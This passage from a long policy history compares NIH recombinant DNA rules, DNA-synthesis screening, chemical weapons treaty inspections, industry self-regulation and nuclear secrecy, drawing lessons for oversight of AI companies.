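| P1 | Good laboratory practice, trained staff, decontaminated waste |
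| P2 | Warning signs, no public access, a steam sterilizer in the building |
| P3 | Air pressure below that outside, so that air flows inward; safety cabinets |
| P4 | Air locks, decontamination of all air, sealed glove boxes, showers |

Biological containment meant using organisms that were unlikely to survive if they escaped. The lowest level required K12 or a similarly weakened strain, and the next level required strains engineered to be especially sensitive to such things as detergents and ultraviolet light. By 1981 no organism had qualified for the highest level.

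The national body, NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, had only one member who was not a scientist when it drafted the original guidelines, but by 1980 about a third of its members came from fields such as law, public policy and public health. Each institution had a local biosafety committee of at least five people, which reviewed its projects. After 1978, a fifth of the local committee's members had to come from outside the institution. If a laboratory broke the rules, NIH could stop funding the offending project or all recombinant DNA work at the institution.

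### Genentech and the synthetic gene

NIH's power came from its grants, so its guidelines didn't bind a company that took no NIH money. In June 1976 some 30 industry representatives met the agency's director, Donald Fredrickson. They were reluctant to promise to follow the guidelines, mainly because they wanted to protect confidential business information.

Boyer and the venture capitalist Robert Swanson had founded Genentech two months earlier. The company had no legal duty to follow the guidelines in any laboratory of its own, but it spent its first $100,000 of venture capital in Boyer's laboratory at UCSF. The guidelines covered all recombinant DNA work at a university that received NIH money for such research, regardless of who funded the project, so they applied to Genentech's early experiments there.

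The rules also changed how Genentech obtained genes. Copying the human insulin gene from natural DNA required a P4 laboratory, the strictest level of containment, because the DNA might carry unknown and dangerous fragments. Boyer didn't want to work in one, so in February 1977 he arranged for chemists at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles to build the gene from scratch. This didn't require P4 containment because the chemists knew exactly what the DNA contained. The method worked for another human hormone, somatostatin, in 1977 and for insulin in 1978, and the drug company Eli Lilly signed a contract with Genentech. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, argues that without Asilomar someone else might have won the race to make human insulin.

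The guidelines steered Genentech toward a safer method because they set requirements according to the hazard and left the company free to find a less hazardous way to make the same product. The synthetic gene also turned out to be commercially valuable, so Genentech lost little by complying.

### What the patent filings did to the pause

Cohen and Boyer signed the July 1974 letter asking scientists to pause certain experiments. In November, Stanford applied for a patent on their basic method because the filing deadline was about to pass. The application did not break the pause, since the letter didn't ask anyone to give up patents. But Stanford was seeking ownership of a technique while its scientists were asking others to hold off on some experiments.

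Few people at Asilomar knew about the patent application. Berg knew and worried that publicity would distract from the discussion of safety. Two scientists who had worked on the experiments, John Morrow and Robert Helling, refused to sign statements that they were not co-inventors. At the conference Helling asked Cohen about the patent, but Cohen would not discuss it.

Stanford argued that a patent could make the technique safer because the university could require companies to follow the NIH guidelines in return for a license. Cohen repeated this argument publicly in June 1976. Yi finds little evidence that the patent had this effect in the race to make insulin. Stanford's licensing manager, Niels Reimers, had written in 1974 that safety depended mainly on scientists acting responsibly.

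The scientists who held back lost the most. Mertz had made recombinant molecules a year before Cohen and Boyer's success became public, and she might have been the first to copy a foreign gene in bacteria if she had finished the experiment. Cohen and Boyer used materials that raised fewer concerns, and they became the legal inventors. The pause was voluntary and brief, but it came while scientists were competing for credit and, increasingly, for money, and nobody had arranged to protect the interests of those who stopped.

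### The breach at UCSF

The best-documented violation happened at a university bound by the rules. In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher in Howard Goodman's laboratory at UCSF, began using the plasmid pBR322 to copy the rat insulin gene. Ullrich thought NIH had cleared the plasmid, but NIH had only "approved" it and had not yet "certified" it for use.

The laboratory learned of the mistake on February 4 but continued the experiments until March 3, finding that one batch of the bacteria contained the insulin gene. The scientists eventually destroyed the bacteria. The university investigated only after rumors spread. Goodman's group then published a version of the experiment that used a different, certified plasmid. Some people doubted that the group had done the work as described, because it had finished only three weeks after NIH certified that plasmid.

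The first mistake came from misunderstanding a confusing rule. The decision to continue after February 4 is harder to excuse. The most likely explanation is competition, since laboratories at Harvard and UCSF were racing for the same gene. A journalist who spent three months in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules."

OTA knew of three violations by 1981, none of which had threatened health or the environment. That could mean that nearly everyone obeyed, or that most violations went unreported.

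### Failed bills and local laws

Congress came close to making the rules compulsory for everyone. In March 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that existing law could not cover all recombinant DNA research and recommended a new law. Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Paul Rogers introduced the main bills that year.

By the end of 1977 the bills had stalled. Scientists had lobbied against them, and new evidence suggested that the risks were smaller than people had feared. A group of infectious disease experts met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, that June and found the alleged hazards unsubstantiated. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had urged tighter restrictions in 1974, reported that his experiments with K12 had convinced him it posed no danger to people.

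Some local governments acted sooner. In February 1977, the City Council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, followed the advice of a citizen study group it had appointed and passed an ordinance that added some restrictions to the NIH guidelines. Berkeley, California, required private laboratories to follow the guidelines. Princeton, Amherst and Emeryville took similar steps, and Maryland and New York passed state laws. These measures were legally binding, but a company could avoid them by locating elsewhere.

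The federal government could also use patents to encourage compliance with the guidelines. According to *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*, no law let the government impose the guidelines on a laboratory that took no public money for recombinant DNA research. But it could process patent applications faster for applicants who certified that they were complying.

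### Trade secrets and the ten-liter limit

In May 1979 the NIH advisory committee voted nine to six, with six abstentions, in favor of compulsory rules for institutions without NIH funding. Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary in charge of NIH, decided to develop a voluntary program instead, and NIH added it to its guidelines in January 1980.

A company that joined the program set up its own biosafety committee and registered its projects with NIH. Anyone can ask to see a federal agency's records, and although the law exempts trade secrets, companies feared that officials might define these narrowly. NIH therefore let a company show its records to an official before formally submitting them. If the official decided that the public would be entitled to see them, NIH returned them. The advisory committee also discussed companies' applications in private, and some members stayed away because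 they objected to closed meetings.

Protecting trade secrets made companies more willing to take part, but it weakened the review. A company could withhold safety information as a trade secret even if the government disagreed, and some of the committee's critics were no longer part of the closed meetings.

NIH's main control over production was a limit on volume. The guidelines banned cultures of more than ten liters unless NIH was satisfied that the scientists knew exactly what the DNA contained and that none of it was harmful. Ten liters is enough for research but not for commercial production, so a company following the guidelines needed NIH's approval to start production. It also needed approval for each increase in scale, which many companies considered unnecessary. NIH later kept the ten-liter threshold in its rules on large-scale work. Above it, there were four levels of physical containment,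 according to NIH's *Appendix K-I. Selection of Physical Containment Levels*.

NIH's advisory committee began reviewing companies' applications in September 1979 but had no expert in industrial fermentation until January 1981. From September 1980, applicants no longer had to describe their equipment. The company's own biosafety committee decided whether the factory met the standard, and NIH's advisers could visit only to gather information. NIH could not punish a company for breaking the rules. Patricia King, a lawyer on the advisory committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds" because the committee seemed to be approving projects over which it had no authority.

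### Why companies complied

OTA found no evidence that companies had broken the rules, but hardly anyone was checking. Still, companies did submit projects and wait for approval, and they had several reasons to do so.

Liability was one reason for companies to follow the guidelines. If an engineered organism had injured someone, a court would probably have used the guidelines to decide whether the company had taken proper care. A company that had ignored them would almost certainly have been negligent. Following them was therefore cheap legal protection, although it would have mattered less for a disaster that would have bankrupted the company anyway.

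Companies also wanted to avoid a law. OTA thought the threat of legislation helped, but warned that newcomers who had not lived through the debates of 1977 might be more inclined to take shortcuts. The threat can't be the whole explanation, because the main bills had failed two years before the voluntary program began.

Companies probably followed the rules mainly because doing so was inexpensive. Drug companies already used similar equipment to keep their products from becoming contaminated. They also knew the rules before they invested heavily, so they could design their plants to comply instead of rebuilding them later. The rules did delay some companies. Two European groups got about a year's head start on the hepatitis B virus while American rules prohibited copying its genes, and some drug companies had to wait for better containment facilities. But these delays were minor compared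 with giving up a major product.

### How the rules faded away

The rules also quickly became less burdensome. NIH made major revisions to its guidelines in 1978 and 1980. By the end of 1980, about 85% of permitted experiments could take place at the lowest containment levels, and about 97% no longer needed federal registration or review. According to the National Academies' *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology*, a chapter from a 1986 book, nearly 90% of experiments were exempt from the guidelines by then.

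Alexander Rich, a biologist at MIT, estimated at a conference in 1985 that scientists had done between 100,000 and a million recombinant DNA experiments without anyone getting even mildly ill. Olson (1986) reports in *Biotechnology* that researchers had come to see the original risks as greatly overestimated or nonexistent. Containment might have prevented some accidents in the early years, but it can't explain why the safety record stayed good after NIH relaxed the rules.

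Companies and regulators therefore avoided conflict at a time when it was easy to avoid. Companies rarely had to choose between a valuable product and a rule they disliked, because NIH was likely to relax the rule soon.

As products approached the market, companies had less use for the NIH committee. By 1985 several had bypassed it and gone directly to the agencies that regulated their products. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could refuse to approve a drug, which gave it much more power over private companies than NIH had. The FDA decided to treat every drug made with recombinant DNA as new, even if it was identical to an existing one. It still approved Eli Lilly's insulin just four years after bacteria first made it.

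Existing law was harder to apply to releasing engineered organisms outdoors. In 1977 the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) doubted that bacteria were "chemical substances" under the main chemicals law, because by the same reasoning every living thing might count as one. In 1983 the NIH committee and director approved a field test of bacteria altered to reduce frost damage to crops. A public interest group sued NIH for not studying the environmental effects, and a judge blocked the test.

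In 1986 the White House published a framework that divided oversight of biotechnology products among the FDA, the EPA and the Department of Agriculture, mostly under existing laws. The voluntary system had covered the period between the first companies and the first products. Compulsory rules then followed without a new law on genetic engineering, because Congress had already given agencies power over drugs, pesticides and chemicals.

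### Screening orders for DNA

A newer voluntary system is meant to stop deliberate misuse. Some companies make DNA from sequences that customers send them, and a customer could try to order the parts of a dangerous virus. In 2009 several of these companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members compare orders with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customers are. The consortium has estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

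The other 20% matters more here than it did under the NIH guidelines. A careless laboratory in 1980 mainly added its own risk, but a DNA supplier that doesn't screen can sell to buyers whom careful suppliers have refused. It can also charge less, because screening costs money.

The US government began with voluntary guidance in 2010. In 2024 it issued a framework that required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened. Like the NIH guidelines, the framework relied on federal funding for leverage, so it didn't cover privately funded buyers. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

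Tests have found serious weaknesses in how suppliers screen DNA orders. In 2023 researchers at MIT disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus and ordered them from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them shipped the DNA. Selling such fragments was legal, but the test showed that suppliers often failed to recognize what they were selling. The researchers worked at a respected institution, so a stranger might not have had the same success. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI-designed variants of toxins and other dangerous proteins could get past screening software. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work.

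The Microsoft case is the better model of voluntary cooperation because the researchers told the developers about the weakness before publishing, and the developers could fix a clear fault at little cost. Better software won't solve the problem of suppliers that don't screen at all.

### What AI companies' commitments have in common with these rules

Since the White House pledge of 2023, AI companies have published their own, more detailed safety policies. The biotechnology record suggests they will keep many of these promises, especially where precautions cost little, protect the companies in court or prevent faults that would annoy customers. OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra fits that pattern.

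AI companies' commitments lack several things that helped the NIH guidelines work. An outside body wrote the guidelines, and laboratories at the P3 containment level needed the same equipment everywhere. An AI company that writes its own policy can rewrite it when a competitor gets ahead. NIH also paid for much of the underlying research, so the scientists whom companies later hired were used to following its rules. Frontier AI companies train their own staff in their own methods and have little federal funding to lose.

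An agreed threshold for the computing power used in a training run could serve as AI's ten-liter limit, since computing power is measurable and training comes before large-scale use. But when a company reached ten liters, NIH knew it was preparing for production and learned little about whether the organism was dangerous, so NIH still had to judge the DNA itself. Evaluators would likewise have to judge the AI model, and they know much less about how to do that than biologists knew about K12.

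Timing is the largest difference between biotechnology and AI. Biologists paused before there were any products or shareholders, and even then Stanford filed its patent during the pause. AI companies would have to pause after committing hundreds of billions of dollars and with customers waiting. The NIH also started with strict rules and repeatedly loosened them as the evidence improved. If AI models become more dangerous as they become more capable, AI companies will have to accept stricter rules over time, which biotechnology companies never had to do.

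## How a weapons ban came to be inspected in private chemical plants

The first biotechnology companies followed safety rules that nobody could enforce on most of them. Chemical companies have less choice, because an arms control treaty lets international inspectors enter their plants to check that they aren't making weapons. American chemical companies opposed a much weaker ban in the 1920s but helped write the current treaty.

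### Dye works and poison gas

German companies such as BASF, Bayer and Hoechst dominated the world market for synthetic dyes before the First World War. Their dye works used the poisonous gases chlorine and phosgene, so when the German army wanted gas weapons, the companies already had the chemicals, the equipment and the chemists. The army released chlorine near Ypres, Belgium, in April 1915 and began using mustard gas, which blisters the skin and lungs, in 1917. BASF adapted a step in its indigo dye production to make the main ingredient, thiodiglycol, which Bayer turned into mustard gas.

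The United States had a much smaller dye industry, and its army built its own gas plants in Maryland. After the war, American dye makers asked Congress for tariffs on German dyes, arguing in part that the country would need their plants to make gas in another war.

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but not making or storing them, and it provided for no inspections. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026) recounts that the U.S. Senate had approved a similar ban from the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–1922, but that the ban never took effect. NTI, a group that works on weapons of mass destruction, suggests that the Senate approved that treaty because a senator had helped negotiate it.

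General Amos Fries, head of the Army's Chemical Warfare Service, led a campaign against the Geneva Protocol, joined by the chemical industry, veterans' groups and the American Chemical Society, according to the online history *U.S. Ratification Failure*. Opponents often pointed out that 25% of soldiers hit by artillery shells had died, compared with 3% of gas casualties. According to EBSCO, the protocol's supporters withdrew it after one day of Senate debate because they expected to lose.

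The industry's influence is hard to separate from the Army's. Fries's service would have had much less to do under a ban, and the American Legion spoke for many men who had faced gas. Dye makers had their own reason to object, since a ban would have weakened their case for tariffs. The Senate did not approve the protocol until 1974.

### Three lists of chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans making and storing chemical weapons as well as using them. Almost every country has joined. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the inspections. The treaty binds governments, so each government has to pass laws that bind its companies. India, for example, makes it an offense to refuse, delay or obstruct an inspection, according to its treaty authority, NACWC.

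WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains that any chemical intended for use as a weapon counts as one, whether or not the treaty lists it. In 2026, five European governments concluded that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a frog toxin that researchers had once studied as a painkiller. The treaty doesn't list epibatidine, but the OPCW's director-general replied that the ban covers any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people.

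But inspectors can't see intentions, so the treaty also lists chemicals in three schedules. A fourth group covers large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons. The inspection figures in the table come from the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

| Group | Examples | Peaceful uses | Yearly amount that a plant must declare | Inspections in 2025 |
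|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | Very few, mainly research and medicine | Almost any | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | Inks and dyes | 1 tonne for most chemicals | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Plastics and pesticides | 30 tonnes | 10 |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many solvents and fertilizers | Very many | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 130 |

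The limit is lower for phosphorus, sulfur and fluorine because nerve agents and mustard gas contain these elements, so a plant that handles the elements is more likely to have equipment suitable for making the weapons.

### One inspection, from notice to report

Suppose a private company makes 50 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year for printing inks. Its government must tell the OPCW by November 1 how much the company expects to make the next year, and by March 31 how much the company made the year before. Of the 90 governments that declared relevant activities for 2024, 21 missed the March deadline, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026).

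If the OPCW picks this plant, it gives the government at least 48 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive. Government officials escort the inspectors, and company staff first brief them for up to three hours on the layout, processes and safety rules. The inspectors then have up to 96 hours on site.

Inspectors follow the chemical through the plant, from the delivery of raw materials to the reaction vessels, storage tanks and waste treatment, and check the company's records against its declaration. If the company began the year with 5 tonnes of thiodiglycol, made 50 and sold 48, it should have 7 tonnes left. If the tank holds only 4, the company has to explain where the other 3 tonnes went, which would be enough to make almost 4 tonnes of mustard gas.

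The inspectors also take samples to check that the plant isn't making undeclared scheduled chemicals. Their analysis software can run in a "blinded" mode, which compares a sample with a library of scheduled chemicals and reports only the matches. This lets the inspectors learn that a sample of the company's ink contains no mustard gas or sarin without learning what else is in it.

Before leaving, the team goes over its preliminary findings with the company and the government. It finishes a factual report within 10 days. The government can add comments, and the director-general receives the report and any comments within 30 days of the inspection. If the government can't explain a discrepancy, the other member states can demand that it fix the problem, suspend some of its treaty rights or take a grave case to the United Nations. The OPCW itself can't fine the company or close the plant.

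### Challenge inspections and managed access

A member state can also demand an inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not. The accused government may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. It can't refuse the inspection, although the OPCW's Executive Council can stop an abusive request by a three-quarters vote. But the government can take up to 108 hours after the team lands to let them into the site. In the meantime, the inspectors watch the exits and check vehicles that leave.

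Such an inspection could expose secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, so negotiators devised rules called managed access. The plant may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and displays, log off its computers, and limit the analysis of samples to whether scheduled chemicals are present. It may also limit inspectors to some of the rooms, which they pick at random. In return, the government must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever the plant has hidden is legal. For example, a company might cover a control panel but let an inspector follow the pipes behind it.

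No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so nobody has tested managed access in a real dispute. The United States weakened the system with a 1998 law that bars inspectors from taking samples out of the country and lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Other governments could claim the same exceptions.

### How much the inspections can find

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025. It plans 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but has warned that rising travel costs and worsening security may prevent it from finishing the 2026 program. Governments have declared roughly 5,000 plants open to inspection. At 200 inspections a year, the average plant would wait about 25 years for a visit, though the OPCW inspects Schedule 2 plants much more often than plants that make unlisted chemicals.

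Governments have committed the worst known violations since 1997. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 but hid part of its weapons program. By March 2026 the OPCW had resolved only 7 of 26 questions about Syria's declarations, and it thought more than 100 places might have been involved in the program. The routine inspections probably do more to keep private companies from supplying a weapons program than to catch a government determined to cheat.

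### Why American companies changed sides

By the 1980s, American companies would have lost very little business under a chemical weapons ban. In 1990 two of them, Occidental and Mobay, refused to sell the Army an ingredient it needed for nerve gas.

Companies also had a reputation to protect. Iraq had killed many thousands of Iranians and Kurds with chemical weapons made partly with supplies from Western companies. In 1989 the American company Alcolac pleaded guilty to illegally exporting thiodiglycol that went to Iran. Honest companies gained from a system that would help them recognize such customers.

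American companies expected inspections under almost any treaty, so they tried to influence the terms. Their trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), advised the negotiators for years, and companies opened plants for trial inspections. The final text includes the quantity limits and trade-secret protections that the companies wanted.

The treaty also penalized countries that stayed out. From 2000, members could no longer trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, and the CMA warned that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the Senate rejected the treaty. The Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997. The trade penalty gave the industry a strong argument in the Senate debate, but the industry had probably helped earlier more because it cared about its reputation and wanted to shape the rules.

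### The inspection plan for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built a huge weapons program, partly under cover of a civilian drug organization. From 1995, member states negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, routine visits to declared sites, and investigations of suspected violations.

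Drug companies feared losing their trade secrets. A drug made by fermentation may depend on a strain of microbe that took years to develop, and because microbes reproduce, a thief who took a few cells could grow more. A few drops of an ordinary chemical would reveal much less about how to make it. Companies also worried that even a false accusation would frighten customers. PhRMA, the trade group for the large American drug companies, opposed routine inspections.

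Ambassador Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, rejected the draft protocol on July 25, 2001. He argued in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) that it would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. According to the Arms Control Association, he also argued that inspections would have almost no chance of finding anything useful at a foreign site that was violating the ban. He said the United States could not support the text even with changes.

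The argument about detection was strong. Inspectors can look for missing tonnes of thiodiglycol, but a biological weapons maker can start with a single vial of anthrax, grow it in a fermenter like those that make vaccines, and sterilize the equipment within hours. The protocol's supporters, however, wanted to make governments less confident that they could hide a program, and even a weak inspection system can do that better than none. They didn't expect every visit to catch a cheat. *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2002) called the American rejection an error.

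Commercial secrecy can't fully explain the rejection, because European governments with large drug industries supported the draft. National security probably mattered more. Later in 2001, the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had been running secret biodefense projects, including one to build a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and visits might have exposed such work. The talks might have failed anyway, since some countries were holding out for concessions on other matters, including export controls.

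Drug companies also had less to gain than chemical companies. Few people blamed them for biological weapons, and they faced no comparable loss of exports if the United States stayed out.

### Bhopal and the industry's own rules

The weapons treaty does little about accidents. On the night of December 2, 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Water had entered a storage tank and set off a violent reaction while several safety systems were out of service. The plant made methyl isocyanate from phosgene, a gas used as a weapon in the First World War. Union Carbide settled with the Indian government for $470 million in 1989.

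People blamed the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable view of it fell from 30% to 14%, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. A Canadian trade association had already started a safety program called Responsible Care. The association's president explained that if a paint company did something wrong, headlines would blame chemicals in general, as *Voluntary Codes* recounts. The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) adopted the program in the United States in 1989 and required every member to join.

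Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices on matters such as emergency planning and pollution. A company had to work on reducing its waste, for example, but it decided by how much. Its chief executive signed a yearly self-assessment, and no outsider had to check it. One board member called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The CMA could expel a company but had not expelled any for breaking the codes.

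### Did members improve faster?

King and Lenox studied 3,606 American chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Their data came from the Toxic Release Inventory, a public record that Congress created after Bhopal by requiring plants to report their emissions. Membership in Responsible Care grew from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996.

A pound of arsenic does much more harm than a pound of alcohol, so the researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and branch of the industry would normally emit that year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level. This let them see whether a company was improving faster than similar companies.

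Members polluted more than similar companies to begin with, and they improved more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members did not.

In a second test, King and Lenox compared each company's record before and after it joined or left the program, and found no significant effect. Few companies joined or left after 1990, so there were few cases to compare. They therefore cautioned against concluding that the program had made companies worse, but they found no sign that it had helped. They argued that voluntary rules may need informed outsiders who can check companies and penalize them.

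### Replies and later studies

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger raised two objections in their working paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* The companies that joined might have been those that found pollution hardest to cut, which would make the program look worse than it was. The figures for changes in production were also unreliable, since a plant whose output fell by 20% might report the ratio as 0.8, 8 or 80.

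They dealt with the first problem by looking for reasons for a company to join that had nothing to do with the plant being studied. Pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey, for instance, might lead Dow to join, but would not directly change pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the program. The working paper had found increases of 7–9% in pollution per employee by some methods and no significant change by others. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that the program reduced pollution on average.

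The results for accidents are more encouraging. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%, though a different method put the effect at only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. An accident can destroy a company's own plant and kill its workers, whereas legal pollution mostly harms other people, which may be why the program did more to reduce accidents than pollution.

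Responsible Care also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company harmed other chemical companies more after a major industry crisis, but that this harm lessened once the program existed. Members benefited from this whether or not they polluted less.

The trade group, now called the American Chemistry Council, made outside certification compulsory from 2005. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) found no clear average effect on emissions either. The certifiers mainly checked whether a company had the required management system, so a company could pass without cutting pollution by any set amount. These studies didn't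 test the kind of oversight King and Lenox had called for, in which outsiders could judge performance and impose penalties.

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6% fall in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017 and outside audits at nearly 1,200 plants. These figures are hard to interpret because the report doesn't compare members with other companies.

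### What would carry over to AI

The chemical treaty shows that governments can open privately owned plants to foreign inspectors. Its inspectors deal with dual-use products every day, and managed access lets companies answer a narrow question without revealing everything they know. AI companies would need similar protection, since their model weights and training methods are worth far more than most chemical recipes.

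Deciding what inspectors should look for in AI is a harder problem. Software can search a chemical sample for sarin and hide everything else because chemists agree on what sarin is. Nobody has a comparable list of dangerous AI models, so evaluators would have to test each one, and they might learn a lot about the company's product. A treaty could ban AI intended for certain harmful purposes, as the chemical treaty bans any chemical intended as a weapon, but inspectors would still need something to count. Many proposals for inspecting AI therefore focus on chips and computing power.

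Counting stocks works for chemicals partly because a company that diverts 3 tonnes of thiodiglycol has 3 tonnes less in its tank. Copying model weights would leave no such shortfall. The 108 hours a government has before a challenge inspection would also be ample time to move or delete the weights, while traces of a nerve agent can remain in a plant for much longer.

The lists also change slowly. Member states made their first additions to Schedule 1 in 2019, more than a year after attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. AI companies may release several generations of models in that time.

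Responsible Care is a reason for caution about relying on AI companies' own commitments, which would also be hard to judge. King and Lenox could test the program only because a law made members and non-members report the same emissions data. AI companies have no common public record of failures and near misses, so researchers can't yet make the same comparison.

The chemical companies supported a treaty that banned products they didn't sell, but AI companies sell the abilities that worry governments. In this respect, AI companies are more like the drug companies of 2001, whose most valuable secret was a living strain that anyone could multiply from a small sample.

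## Government secrecy and company secrecy

Drug companies wanted to hide their microbes from competitors, and American officials wanted to hide biodefense projects from other countries. The law treats company secrets and government secrets very differently. The US government could make almost anyone keep nuclear secrets, including people who had never worked for it. AI companies decide most of what stays secret in their field, and they can hide it from the government as well as from each other.

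### Physicists who held back their own papers

Nuclear secrecy began with scientists. In February 1939, soon after German chemists had split the uranium atom, the physicist Leo Szilard began asking colleagues not to publish results that might help Germany build a bomb. His attempt failed, partly because the leading French group did not join. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes how American physicists began withholding papers in 1940, although an admiral told them the government would do nothing and they could censor themselves as they saw fit.

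In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to review papers on fission before journals printed them. Sensitive papers went only to a few researchers. The physicists who wrote them could publish later under the original date, so they wouldn't lose credit by waiting. The biologists who put off experiments before the Asilomar conference had no similar way to protect their credit.

One of the withheld papers reported that carbon absorbs few neutrons, which meant that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured this absorption incorrectly and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Their program might have gone differently if they had seen the American result.

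In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the leading American scientists had stopped appearing in the journals. He concluded from their absence that their work had become secret and wrote to Stalin urging him to build an atomic bomb, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

Civilians also introduced compartmentalization, the rule that people learn only the secrets their task requires. A committee of scientists under Vannevar Bush adopted the rule in 1940, and it helped convince the armed services that professors could keep secrets. General Groves applied it strictly throughout the Manhattan Project, including to the employees of companies and universities. The rule delayed the work at least once, and it didn't stop Soviet spies. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose study Hatz reviews, concludes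 that even with security as tight as that at Los Alamos, an AI project would have only a short lead over its rivals.

### Information that is secret from birth

The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 would have restricted only technical information and left basic science free. Congress found it hard to separate the two, and news of Soviet spying in Canada and the United States strengthened the case for tight control. Congress therefore created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material for power, unless the Atomic Energy Commission released it.

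Information of this kind is secret from the moment it exists, even if no official has classified it and the government neither owns it nor paid for it. A physicist who worked out part of a bomb design at home could not legally share it with someone who lacked a clearance, and might not be allowed to keep the notes. The 1954 act let companies see much more of this information but kept the rule.

For a long time, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could get publishers and companies to withhold nuclear information or stop research just by asking. At its request, *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb in 1950 and destroyed 3,000 copies already printed, and four companies stopped private research on enriching uranium with centrifuges in the 1960s. Since 1998, the energy secretary or deputy secretary has had to personally approve, in writing, any decision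 to classify privately produced information as Restricted Data. The Department of Energy first classified such information in June 2001, for a method of enriching uranium with lasers.

### The Progressive case

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small magazine, resisted government secrecy by planning to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Without claiming that Morland had seen classified documents, the government argued that the article was Restricted Data even if he had worked out the ideas independently or pieced them together from public sources.

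In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren blocked a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. He found that the article might save a medium-sized country from wasting time on designs that didn't work, though it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many scientists. He also reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine could be corrected later, while wrongly allowing publication might lead to nuclear war.

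The order lasted about six months. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, another newspaper published much the same information in September, the government dropped the case, and the article appeared in November. By then the lawsuit had made the article more useful to a foreign government, because the defense secretary had confirmed in a sworn statement that Morland had the basic principles right.

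Energy Department officials told Congress that the law had worked, since a court had enforced it. Representative Paul McCloskey replied that it hadn't suppressed the information. McCloskey was right about this article, but the law probably stopped other disclosures that the public never heard about. Resisting it could also be expensive. The defendants had to pay about $250,000 in legal fees themselves. No higher court ruled on the case, so it is still unsettled whether the government can make a private person's own ideas secret.

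### Secret patents and the attempt to confine encryption

The government can also keep inventions outside nuclear research secret. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a defense agency can have the Patent Office withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention. The agency's head only has to believe that disclosure would harm national security. At the end of 1958, 6,149 of these secrecy orders were in force, and for the next 20 years there were between 4,100 and 5,100. One order, on radar-absorbing tiles, remained in force for more than four years after the Air Force declassified the tiles.

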